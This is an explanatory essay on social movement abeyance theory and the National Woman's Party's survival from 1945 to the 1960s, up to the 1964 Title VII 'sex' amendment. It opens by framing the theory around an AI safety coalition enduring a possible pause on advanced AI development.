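# How social movements survive quiet periods, and what an AI safety coalition could keep alive during a long pause

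## What does it mean for a social movement to be in abeyance?

A social movement is in abeyance when it has lost most of its followers and influence but has not ended. A small core of committed activists maintains its contacts, aims and sense of identity, sometimes for decades, until conditions change or the core dies out. Sociologists developed the idea in the 1980s, mainly by studying the women's movement in the United States, and others have since applied it to groups such as French Trotskyists. The coalition now pressing for limits on the most capable AI systems could also have to survive a long period of public indifference. If governments halted the development of those systems for some years, much of the alarm that brings the coalition its supporters would probably fade, even though the reasons for the halt might remain.

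The idea of abeyance began as an attempt to explain what happened to American feminism between 1920, when women won the vote nationally, and the 1960s. Johsua recounts in *Abeyance structure* (2009) that the American sociologist Verta Taylor found many ties between the suffrage campaign of 1900 to 1920 and the women's movement of the 1960s. Most studies had overlooked these ties, and Taylor accused specialists on the 1960s of believing in an immaculate conception. In the familiar account, feminism died after women won the vote and came back only in the 1960s, a revival often credited to Betty Friedan's book *The Feminine Mystique*. A short piece on The Society Pages, a social-science website, warns that scholars and journalists ignore a movement's roots when they trace it to one seminal book, whose role is more often symbolic.

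Feminist writers had been making a similar complaint. They argued that there had been a women's movement throughout the century, according to *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, a project page from the Australian National University's School of Politics & International Relations. If they were right, sociologists needed a way to describe a movement that exists even when hardly anyone can see it.

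### Four terms

In *The Symbolic Challenge of Contemporary Movements*, the Italian sociologist Alberto Melucci (1985) defined a social movement as collective action that rests on solidarity, carries on a conflict and breaks the limits of the system it takes place in. By then he doubted that the term still fitted what he was studying. Solidarity here means that people can recognise one another as belonging together. Conflict means that opponents are fighting over something they both value, and the limits are the range of variation that the existing order tolerates. The campaign for women's votes met all three conditions, whereas a union that bargains over pay by the agreed procedure has solidarity and a conflict but stays inside the limits.

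That campaign also shows the difference between a movement and a movement organisation, a formal group that pursues the movement's aims. An organisation can fold while its movement continues, or survive after most of the movement has gone. *From Suffrage to Women's Liberation* describes the suffrage movement as a coalition of people and groups who worked together for a few intense years, with about 95 per cent of participants coming under one body, the National American Woman Suffrage Association. Participants outside it also mattered. In 1916 a challenge from Alice Paul spurred the association's president to concentrate on a federal amendment, and Paul's National Woman's Party later became the main case in the study of abeyance.

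Political opportunity means the features of the political setting that make a movement more or less likely to succeed. *The Temporal Turn in Social Movement Studies* (Montejo‐López, 2026) lists the usual ones as openings in institutions, realignments and alliances among elites, and the likelihood of repression. For example, the suffragists' political opportunity grew in 1918 when they gained an ally in office, President Woodrow Wilson, who endorsed the suffrage amendment.

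Collective identity is the members' shared sense of who they are and what they stand for. A woman who still called herself a feminist in 1950, and whom a few others recognised as one, shared in this identity. Melucci used the term more strategically, for a shared definition of what collective action can and cannot achieve, which people negotiate by repeatedly drawing on their relationships. On his account, people who stop meeting will presumably lose their collective identity, even if each still holds the same beliefs in private.

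### Mizruchi's idea and Taylor's reversal

Taylor took the word "abeyance" from Ephraim Mizruchi's *Regulating Society* (1983), a book about social control. In Johsua's summary, Mizruchi meant the processes, inside or outside institutions, that take charge of marginal and dissident groups and so preserve the social order. For example, a monastery might give housing, an occupation and a rule to live by to younger sons who had no land to inherit and might otherwise have made trouble.

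Taylor's article *Social Movement Continuity* (1989) used the same mechanism to explain how protest lasts, and with it the possibility of social change. If an institution can hold discontented people in place for the benefit of the existing order, it can also hold them in place for the benefit of their cause. French has no literal equivalent for "abeyance", so translations differ in emphasis. Some writers have chosen words for standby or dormancy, while Bert Klandermans and Nonna Mayer, in a chapter on far-right activists, preferred *rémanence*, a word for what persists, which emphasizes the movement's reproduction. The concept applies to movements regardless of the merits of their cause.

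In the process Taylor described, a movement builds a mass base and gains some influence, and then the political and social climate turns against it. A group that never had a following therefore cannot be in abeyance. As supporters leave, the most active members lose their backing and find themselves on the margins politically, and often socially as well. Some may find a routine activity that uses their skills and contacts. Where there are too few such outlets, an alternative structure may form and give the remaining activists a refuge. This keeps them from escalating the confrontation or scattering, either of which can end a beaten movement. Taylor also named five features that help an organisation hold activists in this way, including long service by a few loyal members and centralised control.

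In this account, the core stays together partly because its members have nowhere better to go. If a movement's activists could all find work they liked elsewhere, the movement might leave nothing behind, even if none of them had changed their minds.

### What a core can pass on

A structure of this kind preserves a network of activists, a repertoire of goals and tactics, and a collective identity for a later mobilisation. The activists know and trust one another and can call each other the same evening. The repertoire gives newcomers a worked-out demand and some experience of how to press it. Taylor and Crossley (2022), in *Abeyance*, describe the collective identity as a symbolic resource and a source of solidarity for those who mobilise later. Ideas can also pass more loosely from one mobilisation to the next. Johsua cites Patrick Mooney and Scott Hunt, who found that activists in American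 farm protests repeatedly took up and reworked three broad interpretations of the farmers' situation.

Taylor and Crossley write that a movement in abeyance may provide these links, and that pockets of activity can serve as starting points for a new cycle of the same movement or a different one, but they do not make revival part of the definition. A core that holds out for thirty years and then dies with its last members was therefore in abeyance for those thirty years. They are right to leave revival out, because otherwise the claim that abeyance helps a movement revive would be true by definition and nobody could test it.

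Taylor and Crossley add that movements in abeyance develop ways of acting that differ from those of a mass phase. This complicates the idea that a new movement inherits its repertoire from the core. Habits that suit forty people who have known one another for decades may be of little use to forty thousand newcomers, so even a well-preserved repertoire could fit the new movement badly.

### The dormant organisation and the bodies that shelter its members

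Johsua pointed out an ambiguity in Taylor's definition. The abeyance structure might be the activists' own organisation in a dormant state, or it might be another body in which they spend the quiet years. Johsua's example, the Ligue communiste révolutionnaire (LCR), a French far-left party, fits both readings.

The LCR dates from 1966. It grew sharply during the revolt of May 1968 and benefited from the protests of the 1970s, but in the 1980s it lost many of its members and most of its audience. A small group stayed, with a history of shared struggles and friendships they did not want to give up. The party still had premises and a printing press, and its centralised discipline gave it some stability, so a minimum of activity continued even at the worst point. In this sense, the LCR can be read as its own abeyance structure. Conditions improved with the French protest movement of November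 and December 1995, and again after the presidential election of 2002.

Many of its members, however, thought the party was less useful in those years than unions and associations, so they put their energy into the SUD trade unions, the housing-rights association DAL, and AC!, a campaign against unemployment. There they kept certain ideas and an identity alive. They also stayed in practice and had contacts in many networks, so they were available when new protests began in the 1990s, including the movement against corporate globalisation. Johsua attributes this to members both working elsewhere and keeping the party.

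Below, "abeyance structure" covers both the dormant organisation and the network or setting that shelters its people. This wider usage sits awkwardly with Taylor's sequence, in which activists build a refuge when they lack other outlets, because a trade union is another outlet. In Johsua's account, SUD and DAL carried the movement because they too offered a critique of "liberal" society and a project for changing it. A union with no such project could have given the same people similar work and absorbed them, which would be abeyance as Mizruchi meant it. The same kind of host institution (a body with a wider purpose, in which activists find work, shelter or a platform) can therefore preserve a protest or quietly dissolve it, and one can tell which only by examining the particular case. Johsua's account makes the two readings clear but cannot establish how often either holds, because the LCR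 is a single party and she fitted Taylor's scheme to it after the event.

### Becalmed organisations and latent networks

Two older ideas are close to abeyance. In a 1966 article, Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash described the "becalmed" movement organisation, which has found a niche and some support but has slowed or stopped growing, and whose members no longer expect to reach their goals soon. Garner and Zald (2012) recall in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* that the article grew out of a 1963 seminar (Garner is Ash's later name). The class was arguing about the limits of the "iron law of oligarchy", the thesis that such organisations drift towards bureaucracy and rule by a few. A common corollary is goal displacement, in which the organisation drops its original aim in favour of keeping itself going. Zald and Ash thought this was one of several possible paths, and that an organisation might also vanish,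 split, merge with another or become more radical.

"Becalmed" describes one organisation, whereas "abeyance" describes a whole movement. An organisation can be becalmed while the movement around it flourishes, because livelier rivals have taken its recruits. Members of a becalmed organisation have lost some of their enthusiasm, but if Taylor is right, an unusually strong attachment to the cause holds together the core of a movement in abeyance. The two may look much alike from outside, with an office, a newsletter and an ageing membership, so any claim that a surviving organisation has kept its movement alive should be treated with caution.

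Melucci's term "latency" differs from abeyance more than it first appears to. From research in Milan on youth, women's, environmental and new religious groups, he concluded that a contemporary movement is normally a network of small groups submerged in everyday life. People and information circulate among the groups, and local radio stations, bookshops and magazines give the network some unity. The groups surface over particular issues, such as abortion or nuclear policy, and then return to everyday life. People try out new ways of living and build solidarity during the latent phase, then confront an authority in public during the visible phase, attracting recruits who later join the network.

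Latency, which Melucci called a lasting change in the form of collective action, is not a response to defeat. The participants he described commit part-time, for short periods, and often to several groups at once. Taylor described almost the opposite, a small core of people who stay in one exclusive organisation for decades and wait. Latency is also when a movement creates its new culture, whereas abeyance mainly preserves what already exists.

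Melucci objected to treating a movement as a single being with its own goals and decisions. He argued that people produce whatever unity a movement has, so analysts should not assume it at the outset. Applying this to the peace marches of the early 1980s, he saw a break with the pacifism of the 1950s and continuity with the youth, women's and ecological mobilisations of the 1970s. On this view, a shared cause does not prove that one movement descends from another, and a revival may grow out of movements that worked on something else. Anyone who claims that "the same movement" survived therefore needs to specify which people, demands and ties survived.

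### The objection to waves

Histories of feminism commonly describe waves, with a first wave for suffrage and a second from the 1960s. These waves track public protest, often as newspapers reported it, and so periods with little protest are mistaken for inactivity. Anne Costain traced the rise and fall of the American women's movement through the *New York Times* index, and Paul Bagguley used *The Times* for Britain. Such sources contain little about meetings, lobbying or the running of domestic violence refuges. The ANU School of Politics & International Relations gives two cases in which protest was a poor measure of activity. In Australia, members of the Women's Electoral Lobby complained as early as 1976 that the press thought the movement was over because they were no longer in the street with placards, when in many places the new women's movement was only beginning to influence policy.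 In West Germany, the women's movement had many groups but the lowest proportion of protest events of the five movements Dieter Rucht compared.

The objection also applies to the word "abeyance", which suggests decline and failure, as Taylor and Crossley acknowledge. A movement that has moved into ministries and refuges may have changed its methods without shrinking, and calling it dormant would repeat the newspapers' mistake. But the objection can go too far, because visible activity still matters. Australian feminists won a place for their ideas inside government early, and the ANU School's reading of their experience suggests that such gains do not survive once visible activity outside government has gone. Public protest is therefore a fair guide to part of a movement's strength, though a poor measure of whether the movement exists. Describing a movement as in abeyance requires evidence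 that it has lost members and influence, and sparse press coverage is not enough to show this.

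## How did the National Woman's Party survive from 1945 to the 1960s?

The National Woman's Party survived the two decades after the Second World War as a small, ageing and quarrelsome group. It had a house on Capitol Hill, some money that did not depend on membership fees, and one demand, the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), which would write equal rights for men and women into the US Constitution. Alice Paul, the party's founder, drafted the amendment after women won the vote, and legislators first introduced it in Congress in 1923. The party is the best-documented case of abeyance, but Verta Taylor built her account of abeyance mainly on it, so her theory was bound to fit.

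### The evidence and the postwar climate

Taylor and the historian Leila Rupp researched the party for their book *Survival in the Doldrums* (1987), using long interviews, letters and memoirs. The women they studied saw themselves as heirs of the suffrage movement, and many had taken part in it. Most were white and middle or upper class.

Evidence from letters and interviews overrepresents the women who stayed. A member who lost interest in 1948 wrote no more letters and probably gave no interview in old age, so her reasons for leaving are harder to recover than her friends' reasons for staying. A group that threw its letters away might also look less durable than it was, but the National Woman's Party kept its papers. Parham and McElderry (2003), in *National Woman's Party*, count 200,000 items in its records at the Library of Congress.

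Florence Kitchelt's correspondence corrects some of this bias. Kitchelt was a former suffrage organiser in Connecticut, prominent in the organisations that led the opposition to the ERA for twenty years. She changed her mind and joined the party in 1943, then left it in 1948. *How Did Florence Kitchelt Bring Together Social Feminists and Equal Rights Feminists* (Moon and Sklar, 2010) collects her exchanges with the party's leaders. She had her own quarrel with them, and her complaints need to be read with that in mind.

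The postwar years were hard on feminists. *Modern Woman: The Lost Sex*, a popular 1947 book by Ferdinand Lundberg and Marynia Farnham, denounced them as severe neurotics and blamed them for the country's problems. According to Taylor, only the National Woman's Party still called itself feminist.

The party's most effective opponents, however, were other organised women. Many states had labour laws that applied only to women, such as a minimum wage, and the ERA threatened them. Reformers had good reason to defend these laws, because women's organisations, which were politically stronger than American trade unions in the early twentieth century, had used them as a first step towards protecting everyone. Moon and Sklar point out that the state minimum wage laws of 1912 to 1923, which covered women, became the model for the federal law of 1938, which covered both sexes. The League of Women Voters,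 the successor to the main suffrage organisation, therefore opposed the amendment, and it renewed its opposition in 1943. Eleanor Roosevelt told Kitchelt in February 1945 that she still thought the amendment unnecessary. According to *Dr. Rebecca DeWolf Discusses Gendered Citizenship*, government officials, politicians and legal authorities of both sexes also fought over the ERA until the early 1960s.

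While the party was losing members, the ERA was gaining support elsewhere. The National Association of Women Lawyers endorsed it in 1935, and the much larger National Federation of Business and Professional Women's Clubs did so in 1937. The Republicans added it to their platform in 1940. In 1943 Paul reworded the amendment to follow the text of the suffrage amendment, because critics feared that the old wording would force every state to pass identical laws. The General Federation of Women's Clubs, a former opponent, endorsed it in April 1944, and the Democrats added it to their platform that July. Eleanor Roosevelt dropped her opposition in 1952. "Abeyance" therefore describes the party's following in these years better than it describes the ERA's prospects.

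### How fast the party shrank

Taylor puts the party's membership at about 60,000 in the last years of the suffrage campaign. *The Story of the Woman's Party*, Inez Haynes Irwin's 1921 history, gives 50,000, so the starting figure is rough. By 1945 the party had about 4,000 "general" members, and by 1952 only 1,400. Its list of "active" members shrank from 627 names in 1947 to 200 in 1952.

These figures work out to an average yearly loss of about 14 per cent of the party's general members between 1945 and 1952, and about 20 per cent of its active members between 1947 and 1952. By the same figures, well over nine-tenths of the fall from 60,000 happened before 1945, so the attacks on feminists after the war can explain only the last part of the decline. Victory is a more likely explanation for the rest, since most suffragists had joined to win the vote and left once they had it.

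The active list shrank faster than the general one, which is odd because in the usual picture of abeyance the less committed members leave and a solid core remains. If the general membership fell at a steady rate, it was about 3,000 in 1947, so roughly one member in five was active that year, compared with one in seven in 1952 (arithmetic). One reason may be that general members only had to pay dues, whereas active members had to give their time and, after 1947, endure a bitter split. The true core was evidently much smaller than either list. Losses must also have slowed at some point, because another twelve years at the same rate would have left about 13 active members in 1964 (arithmetic), yet party members still played a part in the Civil Rights Act of that year and in founding the National Organization for Women soon after.

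Taylor attributed the survival of the party's remaining core to five features, which she called temporality, purposive commitment, exclusiveness, centralization and culture. Each helped keep that core going but also deprived the party of something it needed.

### Long service

Taylor used "temporality" to mean how long members stay. Anita Pollitzer, for example, went to Washington to work for the party after finishing college. On the night before Tennessee's decisive vote on the suffrage amendment in August 1920, she dined with the legislator who cast the deciding vote. She seconded Paul's proposal of the ERA in 1923. According to the profiles in the Library of Congress' *Photographs from the Records of the National Woman's Party*, she became national secretary in 1921 and vice-chairman in 1927, served as chairman from 1945 to 1949, and was then honorary chairman until her death in 1975.

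People like Pollitzer needed no recruiting or training. They already knew how to count votes and whom to telephone. Many also shared memories of 1917, when party members were jailed for picketing the White House and guards force-fed some of those who went on hunger strike. These memories gave them a reason to stay loyal to one another even when the ERA was making no progress.

The party survived, but its members grew old. Someone who stood on the picket line at 25 was 53 when the war ended and 68 in 1960. Pollitzer's co-workers had praised her sunny disposition and fund-raising when she was young, but as she aged they challenged her leadership, in private and in public. In August 1954, when Kitchelt was about 80 and Paul was 69, Kitchelt wrote to Paul that "a few old women like you and me" could no more win than lift themselves by their own bootstraps (*Florence L. C. Kitchelt to Alice Paul*,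 1954).

Temporality, or members' long service, explains less about the party's survival than it seems to, because it describes who was left without explaining why they stayed. Any organisation that stops recruiting will consist of veterans after 25 years, and a party that had collapsed in 1950 would also have had plenty of long-serving members in 1949.

### Commitment to one aim

Purposive commitment comes closer to explaining the party's survival. A member with this commitment takes part because she believes in the aim and will do what it requires, whatever the effect on her career or social life. She can also persist for a long time without winning. According to Taylor, party members kept going even though their lifelong commitment left them somewhat alienated, marginal and isolated.

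The party held that labour laws should depend on the kind of work and never on the sex of the worker. It had said so in a 1920s pamphlet and still held that position in the mid-1940s. Such a specific position kept the party's aim clear for decades, but it also guaranteed the hostility of everyone who valued labour laws for women.

Kitchelt tried to get round this in November 1944 by telling Paul that "equal" need not mean "identical". She predicted that courts would leave protective labour laws standing under the ERA, and argued that women, as equal citizens, could have any special legislation they wanted, as men could. If she was right, the amendment's opponents had much less to fear. Caroline Lexow Babcock, the party's executive secretary, replied in January 1945 that the party was unalterably committed to its view, and that using laws for women to get protection for men was the height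 of absurdity.

Ella Sherwin, a proofreader and linotype operator, gave Kitchelt a more practical answer. Women in printing worked beside men and competed with them for jobs, so a law that restricted women's work could shut them out of the trade. Sherwin also said that the amendment then had a definite meaning for both sides, and warned that if Kitchelt kept quoting authorities to prove it meant something else, it might eventually come to mean that. A small group that can't expect to win soon has some reason to worry about this, because a precise demand may be all it has to pass on.

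Kitchelt's approach did win over one important opponent, though slowly. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on the health of industrial workers, wrote to her in August 1945 that most of her objections would fade if Kitchelt was right about the labour laws. In May 1952, Hamilton announced that her opposition had lost much of its force. It is unclear how much credit Kitchelt deserves, because Hamilton's stated reason was that health authorities, employers, insurers and trade unions now looked after women's health at work. But the party's leaders had not tried to persuade Hamilton. Babcock had told Kitchelt that they preferred to ignore their opponents.

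### A closed membership

The party was an exclusive organisation that admitted few people and expected a lot of them. Its leaders chose not to seek a large membership after the war. One member described the party as an "elect body" with a single point of agreement, and said that no mass appeal would ever bring in the right type of woman. Such an organisation spends little time arguing about its purpose because it admits only people who already agree on it.

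Kitchelt's career in the party shows why the leaders were wary. Within months of joining, she convened a meeting to found a Connecticut branch and wanted to leave the party's name out of its title to attract women who disliked the party. Pollitzer reported this to Paul in alarm. By late 1944 Kitchelt was running an independent body, the Connecticut Committee for the Equal Rights Amendment, and telling people that the amendment meant something its author denied. To Paul, this must have looked like proof that new members were a danger. A few hundred more members like her might have changed the party's aim within a couple of years.

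But the policy divided existing members. State branches wanted to admit more members, but the national leadership would not let them. Taylor records that the party lost members in conflicts over expansion in 1947 and 1953. In *Florence Kitchelt to the National Woman's Party* (1948), Kitchelt explained why she would not renew her dues. She wrote that members had "neither vote nor voice" and that the leadership was behaving like a "small God-given committee" that would not share the movement with other women. She pointed to the lack of new leaders and to a humiliation that same week, when opponents of the ERA had run the centenary celebration of the first women's rights convention, at Seneca Falls.

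It is less clear that the party would have gained many members by recruiting more openly. The closest test is the Connecticut committee, which in the same years recruited more freely, listed prominent supporters on its letterhead and made a softer version of the same demand. Moon and Sklar write that its membership "marginally increased" while the party's dwindled. Some of the new members were women who had quit the party. The comparison covers only one state and lacks membership figures, but it suggests that the party could have slowed its decline by recruiting more openly and would still have been small.

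### Control from the centre

Alice Paul ran the party whether or not she held its highest office. The biographer J.D. Zahniser told the National Parks Conservation Association that Paul did not enjoy being the centre of attention but liked to control things behind the scenes. Pollitzer succeeded her as chairman in 1945, but the complaints were still about Paul. In a letter circulated in 1947, a critic accused her of regarding herself and her circle as "an elite with superabundant intellect and talents" and everyone else as common folk.

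Central control suits a group that is short of people. A few women in Washington could make decisions without consulting the branches, many of which were presumably largely inactive, and could keep the party to one aim for decades. But members who disagreed with Paul could not change her mind or remove her, so they either put up with her control or rebelled.

They rebelled in January 1947, over money as well as the restrictions on membership. In 1938 Paul had founded the World Woman's Party to work for women's equality through international bodies, and she had increasingly diverted the American party's funds to it. The rebels called themselves the Constitution group because they wanted the party to concentrate on the US Constitution. Doris Stevens, who had gone to jail for suffrage and written a well-known book about it, led the challenge to Pollitzer. The rebels tried to take over the headquarters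 and elected their own officers. The dispute ended when a federal district judge upheld Pollitzer's claim to the leadership.

Paul had some grounds for her priorities. The World Woman's Party had lobbied for the United Nations Charter to include language on equal rights, and the Charter's 1945 preamble affirmed the equal rights of men and women, though it is uncertain how much the lobbying mattered. Moon and Sklar credit the wording to Virginia Gildersleeve, a member of the US delegation whose appointment the rival League of Women Voters had helped to secure.

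The party lost some of its most experienced people in the split. Babcock, Anna Kelton Wiley, Alma Lutz, Jane Grant, Jeannette Marks and Laura Berrien all left, and all six later served on the board of Kitchelt's committee. Babcock had rejected Kitchelt's reading of the amendment only two years earlier, and Marks had also criticized Kitchelt. Their willingness to work with her afterwards suggests that Paul's methods drove them out more than any disagreement about the ERA did.

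Few of the dissidents gave up the cause. Many went to work in mainstream organisations such as the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the American Association of University Women, while Stevens turned to the Lucy Stone League, another women's rights organisation. In January 1950 Wiley proposed that the whole Constitution group join forces with Kitchelt. Others pursued their own plans. In *Ethel Ernest Murrell to Florence L. C. Kitchelt* (1953), Murrell sought Kitchelt's support for yet another version of the amendment. Taylor argues that centralization protects a movement's core from scattering. In 1947 it kept the party's name, house and records under single control, but it also scattered much of the core. The party was lucky that the women who left had other places where they could still help the ERA.

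### Belmont House and the money

Taylor used "culture" to mean the friendships, habits and symbols that make a group worth belonging to when it is not winning. The party's culture centred on a building. Jones's *A Citadel of Women's Independence* describes how the party occupied four headquarters in its first sixteen years. One landlord evicted it in 1918 because he disliked the publicity from its White House pickets, and Congress later took a headquarters on Capitol Hill to make room for the Supreme Court. In 1929 Alva Belmont, a wealthy New Yorker and the party's president, bought it a house nearby, which opened as the Alva Belmont House in January 1931. The party now owned its premises, so a landlord could no longer evict it for being unpopular.

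Several members lived at Belmont House, and the party rented rooms to scholars, lobbyists and foreign visitors. According to the National Park Service's *History of the House*, some members used it as a hotel and second home until the 1990s. It had a feminist library in the old carriage house and a garden for meetings and parties. Women who spent their days lobbying indifferent congressmen could come back in the evening to people who already believed in the cause. Commitment to the cause and the wish for company are separate motives in theory, but for residents they were probably hard to tell apart, since giving up the campaign would have meant giving up their home and friends too.

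The same atmosphere could put outsiders off. Leila Rupp found that one member wondered in 1945 whether she would be accepted there as a married woman. Many of the full-time residents were older women who liked to reminisce about the suffrage days. The party had opened a tearoom and the gardens to the public in the hope of making allies, and Paul urged visitors to write to Congress about the ERA, but younger women who visited would have met a group that had formed before they were born.

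Jones writes that repairs and maintenance on the house also took most of the party's resources and much of its energy. Twenty-four days after the house was dedicated, a congressional committee held a hearing on a bill to demolish it, and in the 1950s and 1960s the Senate wanted the land for offices. Party members testified to save the house. They talked about the men who had lived there, including a Treasury Secretary under Jefferson and Madison, because official preservation programmes then gave little weight to women's history. Congress responded with tax exemptions and left the house out of its expansion plans.

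This work came close to goal displacement, but the party still used the house to lobby for the ERA during the 1950s, so the term doesn't fairly describe those years. It does describe the later period, when the party gradually turned from lobbying to preservation. The party became an educational non-profit in 1997 and dissolved in 2020, and the house is now a national monument.

Money explains much of the party's survival that Taylor's five features do not. The Library of Congress' *Selected Leaders of the National Woman's Party* describes Belmont as the most important financial benefactor among the party's leaders. The federal government had also paid nearly $300,000 for the previous headquarters. Legacies and gifts from other wealthy women helped keep the party going, and its Investment and Endowment Fund Committee managed its capital. The guide to the party's records gives neither the amount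 that came from legacies nor the cost of the house in an ordinary year.

An organisation that lives on dues has to keep recruiting or close. The National Woman's Party could turn members away because its house and part of its income did not depend on them, so these resources partly made possible the exclusiveness that Taylor emphasises. The split of 1947 also suggests that these resources mattered. The women on both sides had similar records of service and devotion to the ERA, but Paul's side kept the house and the party's funds, and it survived as a separate body with its own headquarters. The dissidents mostly worked through other organisations. Still, an endowment would not have been enough without a few people willing to spend their lives on the ERA.

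The party could not afford to keep publishing its journal, *Equal Rights*, which ran from 1923 to 1954. The journal was probably the strongest link to the party for members in places like Wyoming or Florida who never saw Belmont House, and its loss left party activity even more concentrated in that building. In August 1954, Kitchelt suggested to Paul that the party, which had 1,400 members at the last count, should leave the lead on the ERA to larger organisations and devote itself to the magazine, "with a million readers".

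### The yearly campaign in Congress

The party's core spent much of its working year persuading members of Congress to endorse the ERA. Party members visited congressional offices to ask for commitments, kept a tally of supporters, found sponsors to reintroduce the amendment, testified at hearings and wrote to women's organisations for endorsements. They began again with each new Congress. According to Parham and McElderry, legislators reintroduced the amendment in every session for 49 consecutive years from 1923. The work suited a few dozen experienced people in Washington because it didn't require large numbers and gave each of them a task with a result they could record.

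At first the results were encouraging. Pollitzer's lobbying had helped get the ERA onto the Senate calendar for the first time in 1938, and the Senate voted on it on 19 July 1946. Senators backed it by 38 votes to 35, but a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of those voting, so it fell 11 votes short. This was a remarkable result for a party with fewer than 4,000 members, though the business and professional women's clubs and the General Federation deserve part of the credit.

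The Senate passed the ERA in the next two votes, by 63 to 19 in January 1950 and by 73 to 11 in July 1953. But both times it first adopted a rider from Senator Carl Hayden of Arizona, under which women would keep any rights, benefits or exemptions that the law gave them, then or later. A state that limited women's hours or barred them from night work could call the restriction a benefit and keep it. With the rider, the amendment promised equality but allowed the laws that the party most wanted to end. Senators could vote for it without risk, and the party rejected it. The House did not vote on either version.

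The rider went further than Kitchelt had wanted. She expected courts to spend the first few years of the ERA working out which laws protected women and which discriminated against them, whereas Hayden's wording would have preserved both kinds. There is no sign that he took the idea from her. Even so, Sherwin had warned in the 1940s that the amendment could lose its meaning if its supporters stopped insisting on it, and in 1950 a large Senate majority passed a version stripped of that meaning. The party's rigidity was useful here, because a more accommodating group might have accepted the rider and declared victory.

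The party did not get the original amendment through Congress. A year after the 73 to 11 vote, Kitchelt told Paul that congressmen were "deaf to and tired of us". She wanted endorsements from the two big trade union federations, and a joint committee in Washington that would meet monthly and bind all the organisations backing the ERA. She said its chairman should not be one of the party's leaders, because other groups complained that the party did not know how to cooperate. Congressmen listened to voters in their own districts, but in 1952 the party had only 200 active members for the 531 seats in Congress.

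## Did the surviving core bring about the feminist revival of the 1960s?

In 1964, the House of Representatives adopted an amendment that the National Woman's Party had asked for, adding "sex" to the ban on employment discrimination in the bill that became the Civil Rights Act. Taylor treated this as strong evidence that the party had helped to bring feminism back. She argued that party members played a crucial part both in the amendment and in the creation of the President's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961, and that some of them helped found the National Organization for Women (NOW) in 1966. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the party could have won the amendment and still had little to do with the commission or the founding of NOW.

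### How "sex" entered the Civil Rights Act

The party's standard policy was that any law against race discrimination should cover sex too. Freeman (1991) explains in *How "Sex" Got Into Title VII* that this policy had little to do with sympathy for civil rights. The party's conservative members did not support civil rights, and most would have preferred the government to stay out of employment altogether, but they did not want any group to gain rights that women lacked.

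The party had tried the same move in 1956, when the House was debating a commission to investigate civil rights violations. Representative Gordon McDonough of California proposed that the commission also investigate sex discrimination, at the request of his campaign chair, Mary Sinclair Crawford, a university dean and active party member. The lobbyist for the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation, pressed him to change his mind, and four Democratic congresswomen warned that the amendment would defeat the bill. The House adopted the amendment by 115 votes to 83 and passed the bill, but House leaders had arranged to send it to the Senate too late to become law. Congress passed a new version in 1957 without the amendment, and the party did not renew its request. But the party had learned that a majority in the House might vote for such an amendment. It had also found an ally in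 Howard Smith, a Virginia Democrat who opposed all civil rights legislation but had spoken in favour of adding "sex".

In July 1963 the party nearly missed its next chance. President Kennedy had invited more than 300 representatives of women's organisations to discuss his civil rights programme. The party's delegate, Nina Horton Avery, asked him for a meeting about the ERA as he was leaving, and then left too. She explained afterwards that she had seen no point in waiting because the bill did not mention sex.

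At that point the bill did very little about private employers. Gold (1981), in *A Tale of Two Amendments*, credits the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, with the broader employment section that became Title VII. The federation's lobbyist insisted on it even though Kennedy kept telling him that it would ruin the bill. The party therefore owed its opportunity partly to trade unions, which were among the ERA's main opponents.

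On 16 December 1963 the party's National Council passed a resolution asking Congress to amend the bill. Paul regarded such efforts as "sideshows" to the ERA. No national women's organisation would help, and the Republican congresswoman Catherine May asked 40 allies in Congress, but none would support the amendment. The party approached Katherine St George, the ERA's chief sponsor in the House, and Julia Hansen, a Democrat, but neither would introduce it. Martha Griffiths, a Michigan Democrat, was enthusiastic, but she calculated that Smith's name would bring at least a hundred southern votes, so she and St George agreed to let him introduce the amendment and to back him. Smith had told a committee hearing on 9 January that he had just received a letter from the party and thought he would offer an amendment. Later that month May Craig, a White House reporter and party member, asked him about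 it on national television.

Smith introduced the amendment on Saturday 8 February 1964. He read a letter from a woman who complained that the country had too few men and asked what the government would do for its spinsters. Members laughed, and Griffiths told them that their laughter proved women were a second-class sex. Griffiths and four other congresswomen spoke for the amendment. Edith Green of Oregon spoke against it, arguing that racial discrimination caused far more suffering and that nobody should clutter up a bill meant to relieve it. The House adopted the amendment by 168 votes to 133.

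### The evidence against a wrecking joke

For decades the usual explanation was that southern opponents had added "sex" to make the bill absurd or to split its supporters, and that the plan had backfired. Political scientists call this a killer amendment. Those who support such an amendment prefer the original bill to the amended one, but hope the amendment will defeat the bill. Krimmel (2019), in *Rights by Fortune or Fight?*, acknowledges that the story is understandable, since Smith played for laughs and nine of the ten men who spoke for his amendment later voted against the Act.

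Freeman rejects this explanation mainly because of how the House voted on similar proposals that week. John Dowdy of Texas, another opponent of the bill, moved to add "sex" to four of its other titles. The party had not recruited him. He also moved to add "age" to Title VII on the same day as Smith's amendment. These are the counted votes that Freeman compares:

| Proposal, February 1964 | For | Against |
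|---|---|---|
| Add "sex" to Title II (public accommodations) | 43 | 115 |
| Add "sex" to Title III (public facilities) | 26 | 112 |
| Add "sex" to Title VII (employment) | 168 | 133 |
| Add "age" to Title VII | 94 | 123 |
| Remove Title VII altogether | 90 | 150 |

If members trying to wreck the bill had supplied the majority for Smith's amendment, they should have been able to pass at least some of the other amendments. Instead, several dozen members seem to have come in on a Saturday to vote for this one. In total, 301 members voted on it, and no other count that day exceeded 240. Many southerners had already conceded defeat and gone home.

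The vote counts support her. Smith's amendment to add "sex" to Title VII passed on Saturday by 168 votes to 133. Since 90 members voted to remove Title VII, at least 78 of the 168 did not. On the following Monday, 130 members voted against the whole Act, too few to have outvoted the 133 who opposed the amendment. Gold notes that most of the 168 could still have been opponents of the Act. But unless several opponents voted on Saturday but not on Monday, the amendment also needed votes from members who wanted the Act to pass. These members had a chance to drop the amendment on Monday, but the House confirmed it in a separate voice vote.

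Smith's motives are harder to determine. He had sponsored the ERA since 1943, and in 1956 he had said that if Congress was going to adopt such an iniquitous bill, it should try to do whatever good it could with it. He could have hoped that the amendment would damage the 1964 bill and still have wanted women to benefit if the bill passed. The New York Review of Books mentions another theory, that southern politicians feared a law that would help Black women and give white women nothing. Politicians with that fear could have sincerely supported the amendment without being feminists. The party appealed to the same fear in a letter to members of Congress, quoted by Gold, in which its chairman warned that officials had interpreted bans on race discrimination in ways that hurt "the white, native-born American woman of Christian religion". May read part of the letter to the House.

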